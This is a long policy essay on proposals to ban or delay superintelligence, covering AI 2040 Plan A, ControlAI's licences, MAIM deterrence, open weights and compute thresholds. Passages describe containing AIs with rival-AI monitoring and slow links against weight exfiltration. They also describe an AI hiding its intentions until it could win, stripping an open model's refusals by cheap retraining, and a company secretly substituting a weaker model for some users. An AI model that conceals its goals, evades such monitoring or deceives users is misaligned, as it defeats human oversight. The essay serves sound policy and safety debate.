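The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay. Its scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes what the group thinks should happen, not what it predicts will happen. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without an agreement. With one, the United States and China put almost all advanced chips in data centres that both can inspect, and set a common ceiling on how capable AI may become. Companies keep training and selling models below the ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time.

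Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an account by one of the scenario's contributors, describes a future in which people stop making AIs more capable in the mid-2030s, when AIs match the best human experts. People would then use huge numbers of these AIs to solve alignment before anyone builds something smarter. Nobody would have to trust the AIs at first. They would work in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying out their weights would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch them, and people would investigate anything suspicious. The contributor accepts that these safeguards would not contain a superintelligence.

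In the scenario, if the work succeeds, people give the AIs final control over some dangerous decisions, including whether to launch nuclear weapons, around 2040. Elected leaders and other human rulers keep control of ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon after, although the contributor would wait until 2100 if the aligned AIs advised it.

The planners do not want to keep the limit on AI low indefinitely because they think the danger of waiting would grow. An agreement might collapse. The nuclear treaty with Iran lasted only about two years, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026. Inspectors might also miss about 1.5 per cent of the chips, and the planners calculate that a secret project could use these to gain a decisive lead after more than ten years. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would allow dangerous AI to be trained on fewer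 chips, until a university's computers were enough and inspectors could no longer find every project. Delay would also leave people exposed for longer to pandemics and wars that AI might help to prevent.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes in detail how monitoring would work and how each country could destroy the other's computers if it accepts losing its own, but has no procedures for making decisions. This gap is serious because the United States and China would have to agree again each time they raised the ceiling. If American officials thought a model was safe and Chinese officials did not, the plan would need an option between giving way and destroying data centres.

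### The campaigners' case against waiting

Miotti's main reply to plans for a gradual approach is that time is running out for a ban. He expects better algorithms and more efficient chips, and thinks that within a few years building superintelligence might take so few resources that governments could no longer monitor it. Terrorists might then be able to build it too. He also argues that solving alignment would not be enough, since another company could still rush ahead with an unsafe system.

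Miotti published *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) in TIME on 23 September, less than two weeks after Amodei's first essay, and urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". That phrase fits Amodei's history quite well, since he dismissed a pause in 2023 and asked for a slowdown only after agents had attacked another company. A government that waits for a worse incident may face one too severe to learn from. The day after Miotti's article, Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) welcomed calls at the United Nations to slow the race, but said the situation needed practical solutions.

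*AI 2040* agrees with Miotti that monitoring will get harder. Miotti would use the years in which monitoring still works to establish a ban, while *AI 2040* would use them to build AIs that people can trust. If small groups can eventually train a superintelligence on ordinary computers, the ban will have to be enforced some other way, and people may have no trustworthy AI to help them. A ban therefore does not remove the need for alignment research, and *A Narrow Path* includes a long scientific programme.

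But *AI 2040* might also shorten the time available. It proposes that companies publish everything about their research except the model weights, so that outsiders can check it. This would spread any discovery that made dangerous AI cheaper to train. The plan tries to limit this by steering companies towards progress that needs more computing power and by removing the profit from secret discoveries. Whether that would be enough depends on how often somebody finds a much better algorithm without a large data centre.

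### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

The third group would rely on deterrence rather than trust to restrain rival governments. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), which they model on nuclear deterrence. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory.

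Some of these critics argue that rivals have a reason to stop any country trying to build superintelligence, because that country could either lose control of it and endanger everyone or keep control and dominate everyone else. The rivals might begin by secretly degrading a training run, then attack the data centre's computers, and bomb the building as a last resort. A government that expects this has less reason to try to build superintelligence. Unlike Leahy's answer about China, this argument can also persuade people who think a rival might control a superintelligence.

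Hendrycks and colleagues believe something like MAIM already exists, but governments need to make it safer. They want governments to tell each other which projects they would attack and how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and allow enough inspection to prevent mistakes. They also want governments to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, who are harder to deter. They dismiss voluntary pauses by companies and doubt a moratorium would hold, because governments have no reliable way to verify one.

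In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz argues that deterrence needs more agreement than it appears to. Each government has to believe that superintelligence is possible and near, that a rival believes this too, and that the rival would attack and either succeed or start a total war. Even a real threat fails if nobody believes it. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly judged that nobody would go far enough to stop it. A nuclear test is also much easier to recognise than the approach of superintelligence.

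Sabotage might also delay a project by only a few months at a time. At three months per attack, a ten-year delay would take forty successful attacks. The defenders would learn from each one, and their own AIs would get better at finding damage. Bombing would cause longer delays, but it could lead to nuclear war between the countries most able to build superintelligence.

The campaigners also accept the use of pressure. Under Miotti's proposed treaty, members could use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against a country that tried to build superintelligence. The treaty would come before any pressure, so every country would know what was forbidden, which would reduce the misunderstandings that make MAIM dangerous. But members could do little, short of war, to stop a nuclear power that stayed out of the treaty and could withstand the sanctions.

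Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes a broader case against relying on habits formed with nuclear weapons in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a guest article for the British defence think tank RUSI. He worked on disarmament for years and thinks the world avoided nuclear catastrophe through diplomacy and luck, sometimes very narrowly. He argues that nuclear weapons at least stay under human command, whereas the owners of a superintelligence could not be sure of being able to use it as a deterrent or give it up.

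Browne recalls that before the first nuclear test, in 1945, some of the scientists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, found this extremely unlikely and went ahead. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for superintelligence, and Browne argues that leading scientists see no way to control it. He wants Britain to prohibit it at home and then gather a coalition of countries to do the same, because the AI Security Institute can only test models that companies agree to share.

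The comparison supports a ban until somebody can show that superintelligence is safe, but not a permanent ban, since the physicists did eventually run their test. Browne's position has the same limit, since the 2025 statement he signed asked only for a conditional ban. He also says that no state has an interest in a technology nobody can control. That is true, but a government that expects to control superintelligence will not think his point applies to its own project.

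At least one of MAIM's authors has changed his position in response to events. In November 2026 Wang wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over fully unconstrained self-improvement by AI. *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving* (Faisal, 2026) reported that within hours American lawmakers were quoting this in support of a ban.

### How long, who decides and what comes next

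Most of the disagreement about delay comes from different guesses about how hard alignment is. Suppose that in any year researchers have the same chance h of solving it, if they have not done so already. Their chance of solving it within D years is

1 − (1 − h)^D

If h, the chance that researchers find a reliable solution in a given year, is 40 per cent, two years give them a 64 per cent chance. If h is 5 per cent, they need twenty years to have the same chance. Someone as optimistic as Amodei can therefore think a short slowdown worthwhile, while a pessimist finds even the twenty years of *A Narrow Path* uncomfortably short. These values are invented, and nobody knows the real one. Lifland thinks researchers need many years to find a reliable solution. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research and development and then an international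 agreement.

The milder proposals depend most on trust in companies. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely. Everyone else would have to rely on the company to notice the problem and to act against its shareholders' interests. A law with outside inspectors reduces this reliance, so people who distrust Amodei can still support much of what he now asks Congress to pass. *AI 2040* and MAIM rely less on companies but more on governments, which have their own reasons to want powerful AI.

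ControlAI and its critics also disagree about whether a partial measure makes a full ban more or less likely. If the risk of catastrophe without a ban is 50 per cent, and there is a 30 per cent chance of a ban that would remove it, the total risk is 35 per cent. A partial measure that cuts the 50 per cent risk to 40 per cent would reduce the total risk unless it lowered the chance of a ban below 12.5 per cent. One that cuts it only to 49 per cent would increase the total risk if the chance of a ban fell below about 29 per cent. So the weaker a partial measure is, the less it can lower the chance of a ban before it does more harm than good.

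By this reasoning, ControlAI had good reason in 2023 to oppose a summit endorsement of voluntary policies, because they would have bound nobody. But those policies also led to the commitments companies made in Seoul, and ControlAI later built its own licensing proposal on them, so it accepts some partial measures. Britain may soon provide a better test, because the government refused Sobel's bill but remained open to narrower measures. If it passes one, the campaigners will learn whether the MPs who signed their letter still want a ban.

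## How the campaign treats open weights, and the reply from defenders of openness

In July 2026 the Trump administration considered banning Chinese models with open weights, a narrower prohibition than the campaigners want. The Beijing company Moonshot AI had just announced Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones and that anyone would be able to download for free. Officials hoped to prevent a crippling cyberattack and protect the American lead, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations responded on 24 July with a letter in favour of models that institutions can download and modify. Scott (2026) reported that more than 270 had signed by 3 August. By September Washington had debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open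 Source AI* (2026).

The dispute over open weights matters to the campaign against superintelligence because the licences ControlAI proposes would make some open releases very difficult. But the campaign's leaders have discussed weights mostly in interviews, and the licensing briefs do not cover the subject.

### What Leahy and Miotti have said about publishing weights

EleutherAI became known for giving its models away, and Connor Leahy's official ControlAI biography still describes him as the founder of a community that built the first open-source large language models. In 2022 he told the Open Source Initiative that EleutherAI had never wanted to publish everything, and that people had drawn the wrong conclusion from its releases. He said some groups loosely associated with EleutherAI did want to publish everything and that he strongly disagreed with them, but he did not name them.

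Leahy defended EleutherAI's own releases on narrower grounds. Training a large model is very expensive, but experimenting on a finished one costs far less, so a group that paid for the training once could give academic and safety researchers something to study. EleutherAI's models were also smaller and weaker than GPT-3. He thought OpenAI had already done 99 per cent of the damage by publishing its GPT-3 paper, which showed that such a model was possible. He also argued that a government that wanted such a model for disinformation could buy a supercomputer.

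He would not have released a model far beyond anything that existed, because nobody would know what it could do. He was glad that the optimists had won the old argument about electricity in the home, but he called nuclear weapons, which also use electricity, "a whole different class of thing". He thought the optimists had the somewhat stronger case about the language models of 2022.

Leahy made the same point after he stopped running EleutherAI, in a forum comment correcting someone who had described Conjecture as a change in his beliefs. He wrote that EleutherAI had delayed publishing some of its discoveries and never published others because the information could be dangerous, and that it would not release anything that pushed the frontier forward.

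The rule has stayed much the same, but his opinion of the models has changed. In November 2024 he told the Future of Life Institute that the first AGI was more likely to come from a large company with a gigantic training run, but that he would not be surprised if it came from open source. He said companies take fewer risks as they grow, while independent developers try all sorts of strange ideas, so if AGI needs a strange idea, he expected it to come from them. Some open-source work had already surprised him, but he declined to say which, apparently to avoid drawing attention to it.

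He also said that Llama 3, a model Meta had published, made AGI easier to build than Llama 2 had, and that "we're already past the event horizon". He thought a dedicated group of hackers with Llama 3, a few consumer graphics cards and a lot of luck could perhaps already build AGI. He reasoned that models have abilities most users never bring out, and that turning them into AGI is an engineering problem, as turning uranium into a bomb once was. Two years later, no such group has succeeded. This is only slight evidence against his claim, since he said the group would need a lot of luck, but he offered little evidence for it.

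His tone hardened again in 2026. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour put "releasing open-source software" first in a list of things American companies have done to undermine national security. They argue that the United States would never let Lockheed Martin give away its weapons. The phrase literally covers a lot of harmless software, which they presumably did not intend. They also object to leaks through research papers that reveal key techniques, public access with weak safeguards, and employees who leave for Chinese companies. They were writing for Americans worried about China, and their point has weakened since, because the best open models are now Chinese.

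Miotti prefers the term "open weights", because companies that release powerful models rarely publish everything needed to reproduce them. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. When the Future of Life Institute asked Miotti whether non-proliferation would limit open releases, he said that free distribution becomes untenable above a certain level of capability and danger, because the eight billion people who could then obtain the system include terrorists and sociopaths. If only one person in a hundred million would use it to kill on a large scale, that is still about eighty people.

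He did not say what the level is, and neither the published summary of *A Narrow Path* nor the argument of *The Compendium* helps identify it. The summary does not mention weights, and *The Compendium* opposes building AGI whether or not the developer means to publish it.

### Whether a licensed model could be published

ControlAI's briefs never mention open weights, so readers can only infer the effect on open models from the proposed rules. The training licence would apply to training runs above 10^25 FLOP. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest Llama 3, reaches that threshold after training on about 4.1 trillion tokens. Open models have already passed the European Union's identical threshold, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*. The licence would therefore apply to the kind of open model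 that developers already publish.

An applicant has to explain how it would shut the model down if the risks became unacceptable. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can switch it off. But as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* says, nobody can revoke a download or limit how much a model does on somebody else's hardware. A developer planning to release the weights could only promise to withhold them until it was sure that nobody would ever need to shut the model down.

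The safety case would also be harder for an open developer to make. The country-neutral brief calls for a robust argument that an AI won't use its dangerous capabilities. A closed developer can point to the model's refusals and to its own monitoring of customers, but anyone with open weights can train the refusals away and run the model unmonitored. An open developer would therefore have to show that the model lacks the dangerous capabilities and that nobody could cheaply add them.

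This is difficult because the methods for adding them keep improving. In a LessWrong discussion of *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, a commenter pointed out that people may draw abilities from an open model long after its release, once newer models have shown how. The commenter's example was Llama-3-405B, which people can now retrain with very little computation. One pass through a thousand worked examples of 10,000 tokens each takes about 2.4 × 10^19 operations, roughly 1/400,000 of the training threshold. Fifty H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would finish in about twenty minutes.

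ControlAI's compute licence starts at about a hundred such chips, so its customer checks would not necessarily reveal this. The application licence is supposed to catch people who upgrade an approved model, but it depends on them applying. Someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards will not apply, and the original developer may not know who they are.

A developer could still conceivably release a model above the threshold lawfully. It might run the model privately for a year while outsiders tried hard to get something dangerous out of it, then publish the weights if they failed. The briefs neither forbid this nor require the regulator to allow it. A cautious regulator would probably refuse most models near the frontier. In practice, the licence would then ban many open releases, though ControlAI has not called it a ban.

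The application licence covers products built on a licensed model, which also leaves a gap for foreign models. Kimi K3 would have no British or American licence, and ControlAI does not explain whether a company could still build on it. If companies could, the rules would hold back open developers at home while their customers used Chinese models. If they could not, the licence would amount to something like the ban that Washington declined to impose.

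ControlAI's 2026 draft bill does not include a licensing system, but a court might treat publishing a model that is good at hacking as recklessly helping to develop superintelligence. This reading of the bill is an inference.

### The case for openness

In a 2024 report, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote that open weights weaken a few companies' control of the market, let people with modest resources do AI research, and let users keep their data private. Mozilla gives the examples of a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who use phones without a signal to diagnose diseased cassava leaves. Small models like these would not need a training licence, so they are a good argument against a general ban on open weights but a weak one against ControlAI's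 threshold.

Research on large models is a better argument for open weights, and Leahy made it in 2022. Open weights let outsiders examine a model's internal workings and retrain it without anyone's permission. *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*, a Hear This Idea podcast episode with a researcher on the subject, discusses how open weights are used in safety research and when the harms might outweigh that benefit. The campaigners need this research more than most people do, because they say nobody understands how these systems work. A regulator could give selected researchers private access, but the regulator or the company would then decide who gets it.

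An episode in 2026 shows why researchers dislike that dependence. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it had the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answer questions on risky topics. It told users about the switch, except when their questions looked like attempts at distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* recounts that researchers accused the company of hindering open research and misleading its users, and that Anthropic apologised. Someone who runs a downloaded model does not have to worry about a secret substitution.

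The objection with the widest consequences is that restrictions would concentrate power. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues that they will not stop the people best able to abuse AI, who can train their own models or obtain existing ones through bribery, blackmail or theft. The most powerful technology would then belong to the very rich and those willing to steal it. Howard warns that these groups might become stronger than any state, and that great differences in power have often led to violence and subjugation. Martin Casado, a venture investor, made a similar argument in a statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office, calling open-source AI a democratising force that keeps models out of the hands of "an exclusive elite".

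The campaigners share much of this fear. Leahy says no private company should build AGI, and he and Alfour quote an AI company's chief executive admitting that such companies might try to seize power. They also accept that closed models leak, since unauthorised people obtained access to Mythos. They reply to Howard that a ban would prevent anyone from dominating the world with a superintelligence, because nobody would have one. This argument works if the ban holds everywhere.

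It does not deal with the AI that would remain legal. AI Frontiers notes that closed developers can comply with licensing more easily because they control who uses their models. The strongest permitted systems would therefore tend to belong to them or, under *A Narrow Path*, to GUARD. This makes Howard's objection a better argument against the licences and GUARD than against a ban on superintelligence. To answer the objection, ControlAI could propose rights of access for outside researchers and a limit on how much of the licensed industry any one company may own.

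Open weights spread power less evenly than their supporters sometimes suggest. At two bytes per parameter, a 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 810 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of ten H100 GPUs. A university or a small country can afford to run that, but most households cannot. Publishing the weights would protect people from having only two or three suppliers, but it would not by itself give each person a frontier AI.

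Governments can concentrate power as well. In June 2026 the American government used export controls to force Fable off the market. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted to block it for everyone, Americans included, and had in effect created a licensing regime. Customers lost a model they relied on. If they had downloaded the weights, no government could have taken it from them, but for the same reason no government could have stopped an open model that turned out to be dangerous. Defenders of openness and campaigners for a ban can both use this case, and it is hard to design a system that prevents governments from taking models away from users but still lets them stop dangerous ones.

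*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website of the allied campaign If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, answers the fear of authoritarian control much as Miotti does, by arguing that states already ban some weapons without becoming totalitarian. That is a fair reply about superintelligence, but requiring permission to publish any large model would give governments much wider power. Jeffries, in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, mocks the comparison with nuclear weapons, which he thinks the powerful use to treat everyone else as too stupid to be trusted. Miotti makes that comparison only for systems above a certain level of danger, but he does not specify the level, so readers like Jeffries have little reason to believe that the restrictions would stop there.

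Closed companies would also gain a lot financially if open models disappeared, because open models can undercut them on price. A million tokens of output cost $4.40 from the open Chinese model GLM-5.2, compared with $50 from Fable 5. Lawfare noted in July that one source had told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies were lobbying for a ban. But OpenAI signed the letter in favour of open weights, and its president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune that he did not support banning Chinese open models.

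### How much protection a lag provides

Scott Alexander, a blogger who worries about superintelligence and is neutral about open weights, thinks open weights add little to the danger of an AI takeover. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), he argues that nobody can currently align AI, so hobbyists would not be undoing any control that the large companies have achieved. If the companies did learn to align their models, those models would be about six months ahead of the best open ones. The aligned AIs could use that time to warn people and prepare defences, and he expects them to keep their advantage afterwards.

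Six months now looks like a slight overestimate. Mozilla estimated in September, using data from METR, that open models complete tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones do. At that lag, the best closed model can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can, so when the closed model can manage tasks that take humans twelve hours, the open one can manage tasks that take about seven. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag at four months. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, put it at two to five months in its autumn report, according to the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*.

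The lag may also be shrinking. By Mozilla's figures, the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. The rates may not continue, because some open developers probably rely on distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers, and this is easier than overtaking the other model.

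Averages hide large differences between subjects. In July the UK's AI Security Institute found that open models had narrowed the gap in hacking that year (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). Yet a British test found that Kimi K3 was far behind the frontier in hacking, and it was also behind in mathematics. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests distillation as a possible reason. These comparisons also leave out models that companies withhold from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April, so the lag behind the most capable model in existence is probably longer.

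Alexander's argument can still hold with a shorter lag, because if AI starts to improve much faster, four months will mean a larger gap in capability between open and closed models than it does now. But the argument depends on the leading companies having aligned their models, which Leahy does not expect, and on their staying ahead. Lifland estimated that Amodei's waiting rule would delay the automation of AI research by about two months. If developers of open models did not wait as well, the delay could use up about half the lead. That risk illustrates the "much higher need for coordination" that Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, expects the new competition to create.

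### Waiting for an attack, or drawing a line before one

Alexander is more worried that people will use open models to hack computers or make biological weapons, but he would not spend effort on a ban now. He thinks the public resents precautions against a disaster that has not happened and supports almost any precaution after one that has. Campaigners should therefore, he argues, save their influence for dangers where the first disaster would be too late. Superintelligence is such a danger because it would hide its intentions until it could win, whereas governments would act against hacking long before criminals brought down the internet.

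He makes the same argument, less confidently, about biological weapons. The median attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and he expects governments to panic over the first small success. He admits that attacks are rare and AI advances quickly, so there might be no attempt between the small improvement and the enormous one.

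Going from attacks twice as deadly to attacks a thousand times as deadly takes about nine doublings. If deadliness grew as fast as the length of the tasks open models can complete, that would take about 35 months, which leaves some time for a warning. Nobody knows whether it would grow at that rate. An attacker may be missing only one difficult step, and a model that supplies it could make a failing attack succeed at once.

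A late ban would stop new releases but leave published models in circulation, which is another weakness that Alexander does not discuss. If governments took a year to act after the first attack, open models could by then, at the present rate, handle tasks about eight times as long. Attackers would keep those models and benefit from later methods of getting more out of them. Waiting is more defensible for hacking than for biological attacks, because defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses in software. A company can also repair a program faster than people can develop and distribute a vaccine.

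This is the best reason to draw a line before an attack. On this view, a developer may keep publishing models until tests show that one could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic supports open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". Alexander calls this position ambiguous because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several tiers of openness and would base each decision on how safe the developer has shown the model to be.

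Such a line would probably allow more than ControlAI's licences, since a large model that knew nothing useful about pathogens could pass. It would be hard to administer because the tests would have to include retraining by skilled outsiders and leave a margin for methods not yet invented. A rich company could afford this more easily than a small open-source team, and Mishcon de Reya has the same reservation about Anthropic's proposals. Public funding for the tests would partly address that objection.

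### Whether a ban needs its own rule on weights

A law against building superintelligence doesn't need a separate clause about publishing it. The difficulty is with weaker models that other people might develop further. In 2016, Alexander objected to OpenAI's plan to be open because he expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone who had them to run a frontier laboratory. He now thinks that people with open weights can use a model but not improve it. If he is right, regulators can focus on large amounts of computing power, and open weights are mainly a concern for preventing crime and terrorism.

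Leahy's remark about Llama 3 implies the opposite. If a few lucky hackers could build AGI from a model that is already public, a rule on weights would come too late for that model, though it could still keep them from starting with a better one. The evidence so far supports Alexander, since cheap retraining has made open models more useful without letting small groups overtake the large companies. That could change if someone found one of the far more efficient algorithms that Leahy believes exist.

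ControlAI's red line on AIs improving AIs gives a stronger reason for a rule on open weights. A company that runs its own model can see when a customer is using it for AI research and stop them, but nobody can watch every copy of a published model. Once a published model can do this research by itself, any group with enough chips could break the red line in private. A commenter on *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* therefore wanted developers to stop publishing models before they can do AI research on their own. The commenter suggested a clear limit: whether a model can survive and copy itself without human help.

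A ban on superintelligence would benefit from a rule like that, with the same margin for later improvements that a biological limit needs. It would not have to cover every model above 10^25 FLOP, but it would need China's cooperation, because a British or American rule would not bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them.

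ControlAI should in any case say how its licences would affect open models. Alexander advises people who worry about superintelligence to support good policies even if these happen to damage open weights, but to admit the damage. A legislator who read all of ControlAI's current licensing briefs would not learn that the new regulator might stop most open releases near the frontier.

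## Whether a ban could be defined and enforced

Even a government that accepts the campaigners' whole argument has to define what it forbids, keep that definition useful as methods improve, and check whether other countries comply. Critics expect a ban to fail on all three counts. The campaigners and their allies propose more intrusive measures to answer the harder objections.

### Defining superintelligence before anyone has built one

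Any legal definition of superintelligence has to describe something nobody has seen. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It defines superintelligence as an AI so far beyond people that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test whether a system meets this definition.

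Their draft avoids the problem by hardly using the definition. It limits the size of training runs and presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Speed limits work the same way, since the police do not have to prove that a speeding driver would have hit somebody. ControlAI's licences and the precursors in its British bill rest on the same idea, which is the campaigners' best reply to the objection. But the law then needs a measure that rises with the danger, and every candidate is flawed.

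Tests of what a model can do come closest to measuring the danger itself, but a developer can run them only on a model it has already trained. Scher and colleagues point out that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training. A test also puts an upper limit on a model's ability only while the model still fails part of it, because a model that passes everything might be much better than the test requires. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that companies justify releasing their models partly by such upper limits, and mentions testing models on unsolved problems as one possible way to keep setting them. Failure on an unsolved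 problem is reassuring only if somebody knows how hard the problem is, which is difficult to judge before anyone has solved it.

A developer can calculate the total computation for a training run before it begins, and an inspector can check it roughly from the number of chips and days. But the total is a poor guide to ability, partly because a developer can build on somebody else's model. Suppose one company uses 10^26 FLOP to train a large model, and another uses 10^24 to train a small one to imitate the large model's answers. The usual count for the small model is 10^24, which leaves out the computation used to train the large one.

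Anthony Aguirre, who organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, would count the large model's training towards the total of a small model trained on its answers. Under the accounting rules in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, the small model's total comes to 1.01 × 10^26. This closes the loophole in principle, but an inspector would have to know which model supplied the answers, and a company that had copied a rival would have good reason not to say.

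Aguirre also sorts AI systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold is intelligent but not general, a self-driving car is autonomous but not general, and GPT-4 is general but not strong in autonomy or intelligence. A system strong in all three would need a regulator's approval before training and a safety case before deployment. This test is easier to apply than a comparison with all of humanity, and it excludes most software. However, an agent that works unsupervised for hours and matches experts at many tasks is arguably strong in all three, so the category may already include the leading products of 2026. Aguirre would forbid a model outright only if it also exceeded a limit on computation.

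In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggests that companies instead compare models by pretraining loss. This is the average error a model makes when it predicts unseen text, before developers train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. It gives a regulator a single number early in a model's development. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied two weeks later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

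The most serious problem is that later training can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was a better predictor than its o3, with a loss of 0.876 compared with 0.902. But o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index of general ability and GPT-4.5 scored 137, according to a Chinese account of Kaplan's post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A law banning models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

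Kaplan also thinks that companies could make their loss look worse with almost no harm to their business, because customers do not pay for low loss, and that a cap on pretraining would push companies to rely more on later training, which may be more dangerous. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that companies use different data and split text differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Loss may still be useful as a warning inside one company, where the data and the way text is split can stay the same.

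A ban on precursors to superintelligence, above all automated AI research, would not require measuring general ability. The wording proposed so far has been vague, such as "major role" in *A Narrow Path*. A law could be more precise by capping the share of a company's AI research that AI performs, which Anthropic proposes to report for its own research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

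The figures would come from the companies' own records, so outsiders would need to check them. AI already does part of this research, so a limit on this precursor would not serve as an early warning, and laboratories would have to change how they work as soon as the law took effect. The ban would also not cover a breakthrough that people made without much help from AI.

In September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies (The News International, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*, 2026). A statute can define its own terms, so the order should not affect how a court reads Sanders and Casar's bill. But a campaign to ban superintelligence may now sound to some voters like a campaign to ban all AI.

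### What better methods do to a limit on computation

Nathan Helm-Burger, an AI safety researcher, objected that monitoring large data centres does not stop people from finding better methods. The size of the problem depends on how quickly methods improve. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, which means that a developer can reach the same ability with a sixth of the computation a year later. If a model takes C operations today and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years an equally capable model takes

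C / g^t

The table starts from a model at ControlAI's licence threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It includes an older estimate of threefold a year, which Scher and colleagues use. The last column shows how long the work would take on 100 H100s, again running at 40 per cent of their top speed. That number of chips is roughly the most that ControlAI would leave unlicensed.

| Years from now | FLOP needed, at threefold a year | FLOP needed, at sixfold a year | Time on 100 H100s, at sixfold a year |
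|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 8 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 16 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 13 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^21 | 9 hours |
| 20 | 2.9 × 10^15 | 2.7 × 10^9 | Less than a millionth of a second |

The last row cannot be right, because a developer with that many operations could not perform even one for each of the more than 2.7 billion words in English Wikipedia. The trend must slow down long before twenty years have passed, and nobody knows when. The rows for one and three years are more believable, but they also assume that a recent average will continue and that it applies equally to big companies and to people with a few chips.

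Both assumptions are doubtful. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of AI ability grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, so the pace has not been constant. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the pace also depends on scale, because many improvements help large training runs a lot and small ones hardly at all. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a design that activates only part of a model at a time makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. If most improvements are like this, a small secret project would gain much less from them than the table suggests.

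A ban would also change the trend. Companies find better methods by running experiments that need a great many chips, and Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Taking most of it away should slow the search for better methods. This is a good reply to Helm-Burger, because limiting hardware would then partly limit research too. No country has tried it, though, so we can only guess how much the search would slow.

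Evidence from the companies suggests that efficiency has already weakened some limits on training compute. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). California and New York both use 10^26 to decide which models their safety laws cover. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a company might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single run. 机器之心 also reports that Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25.

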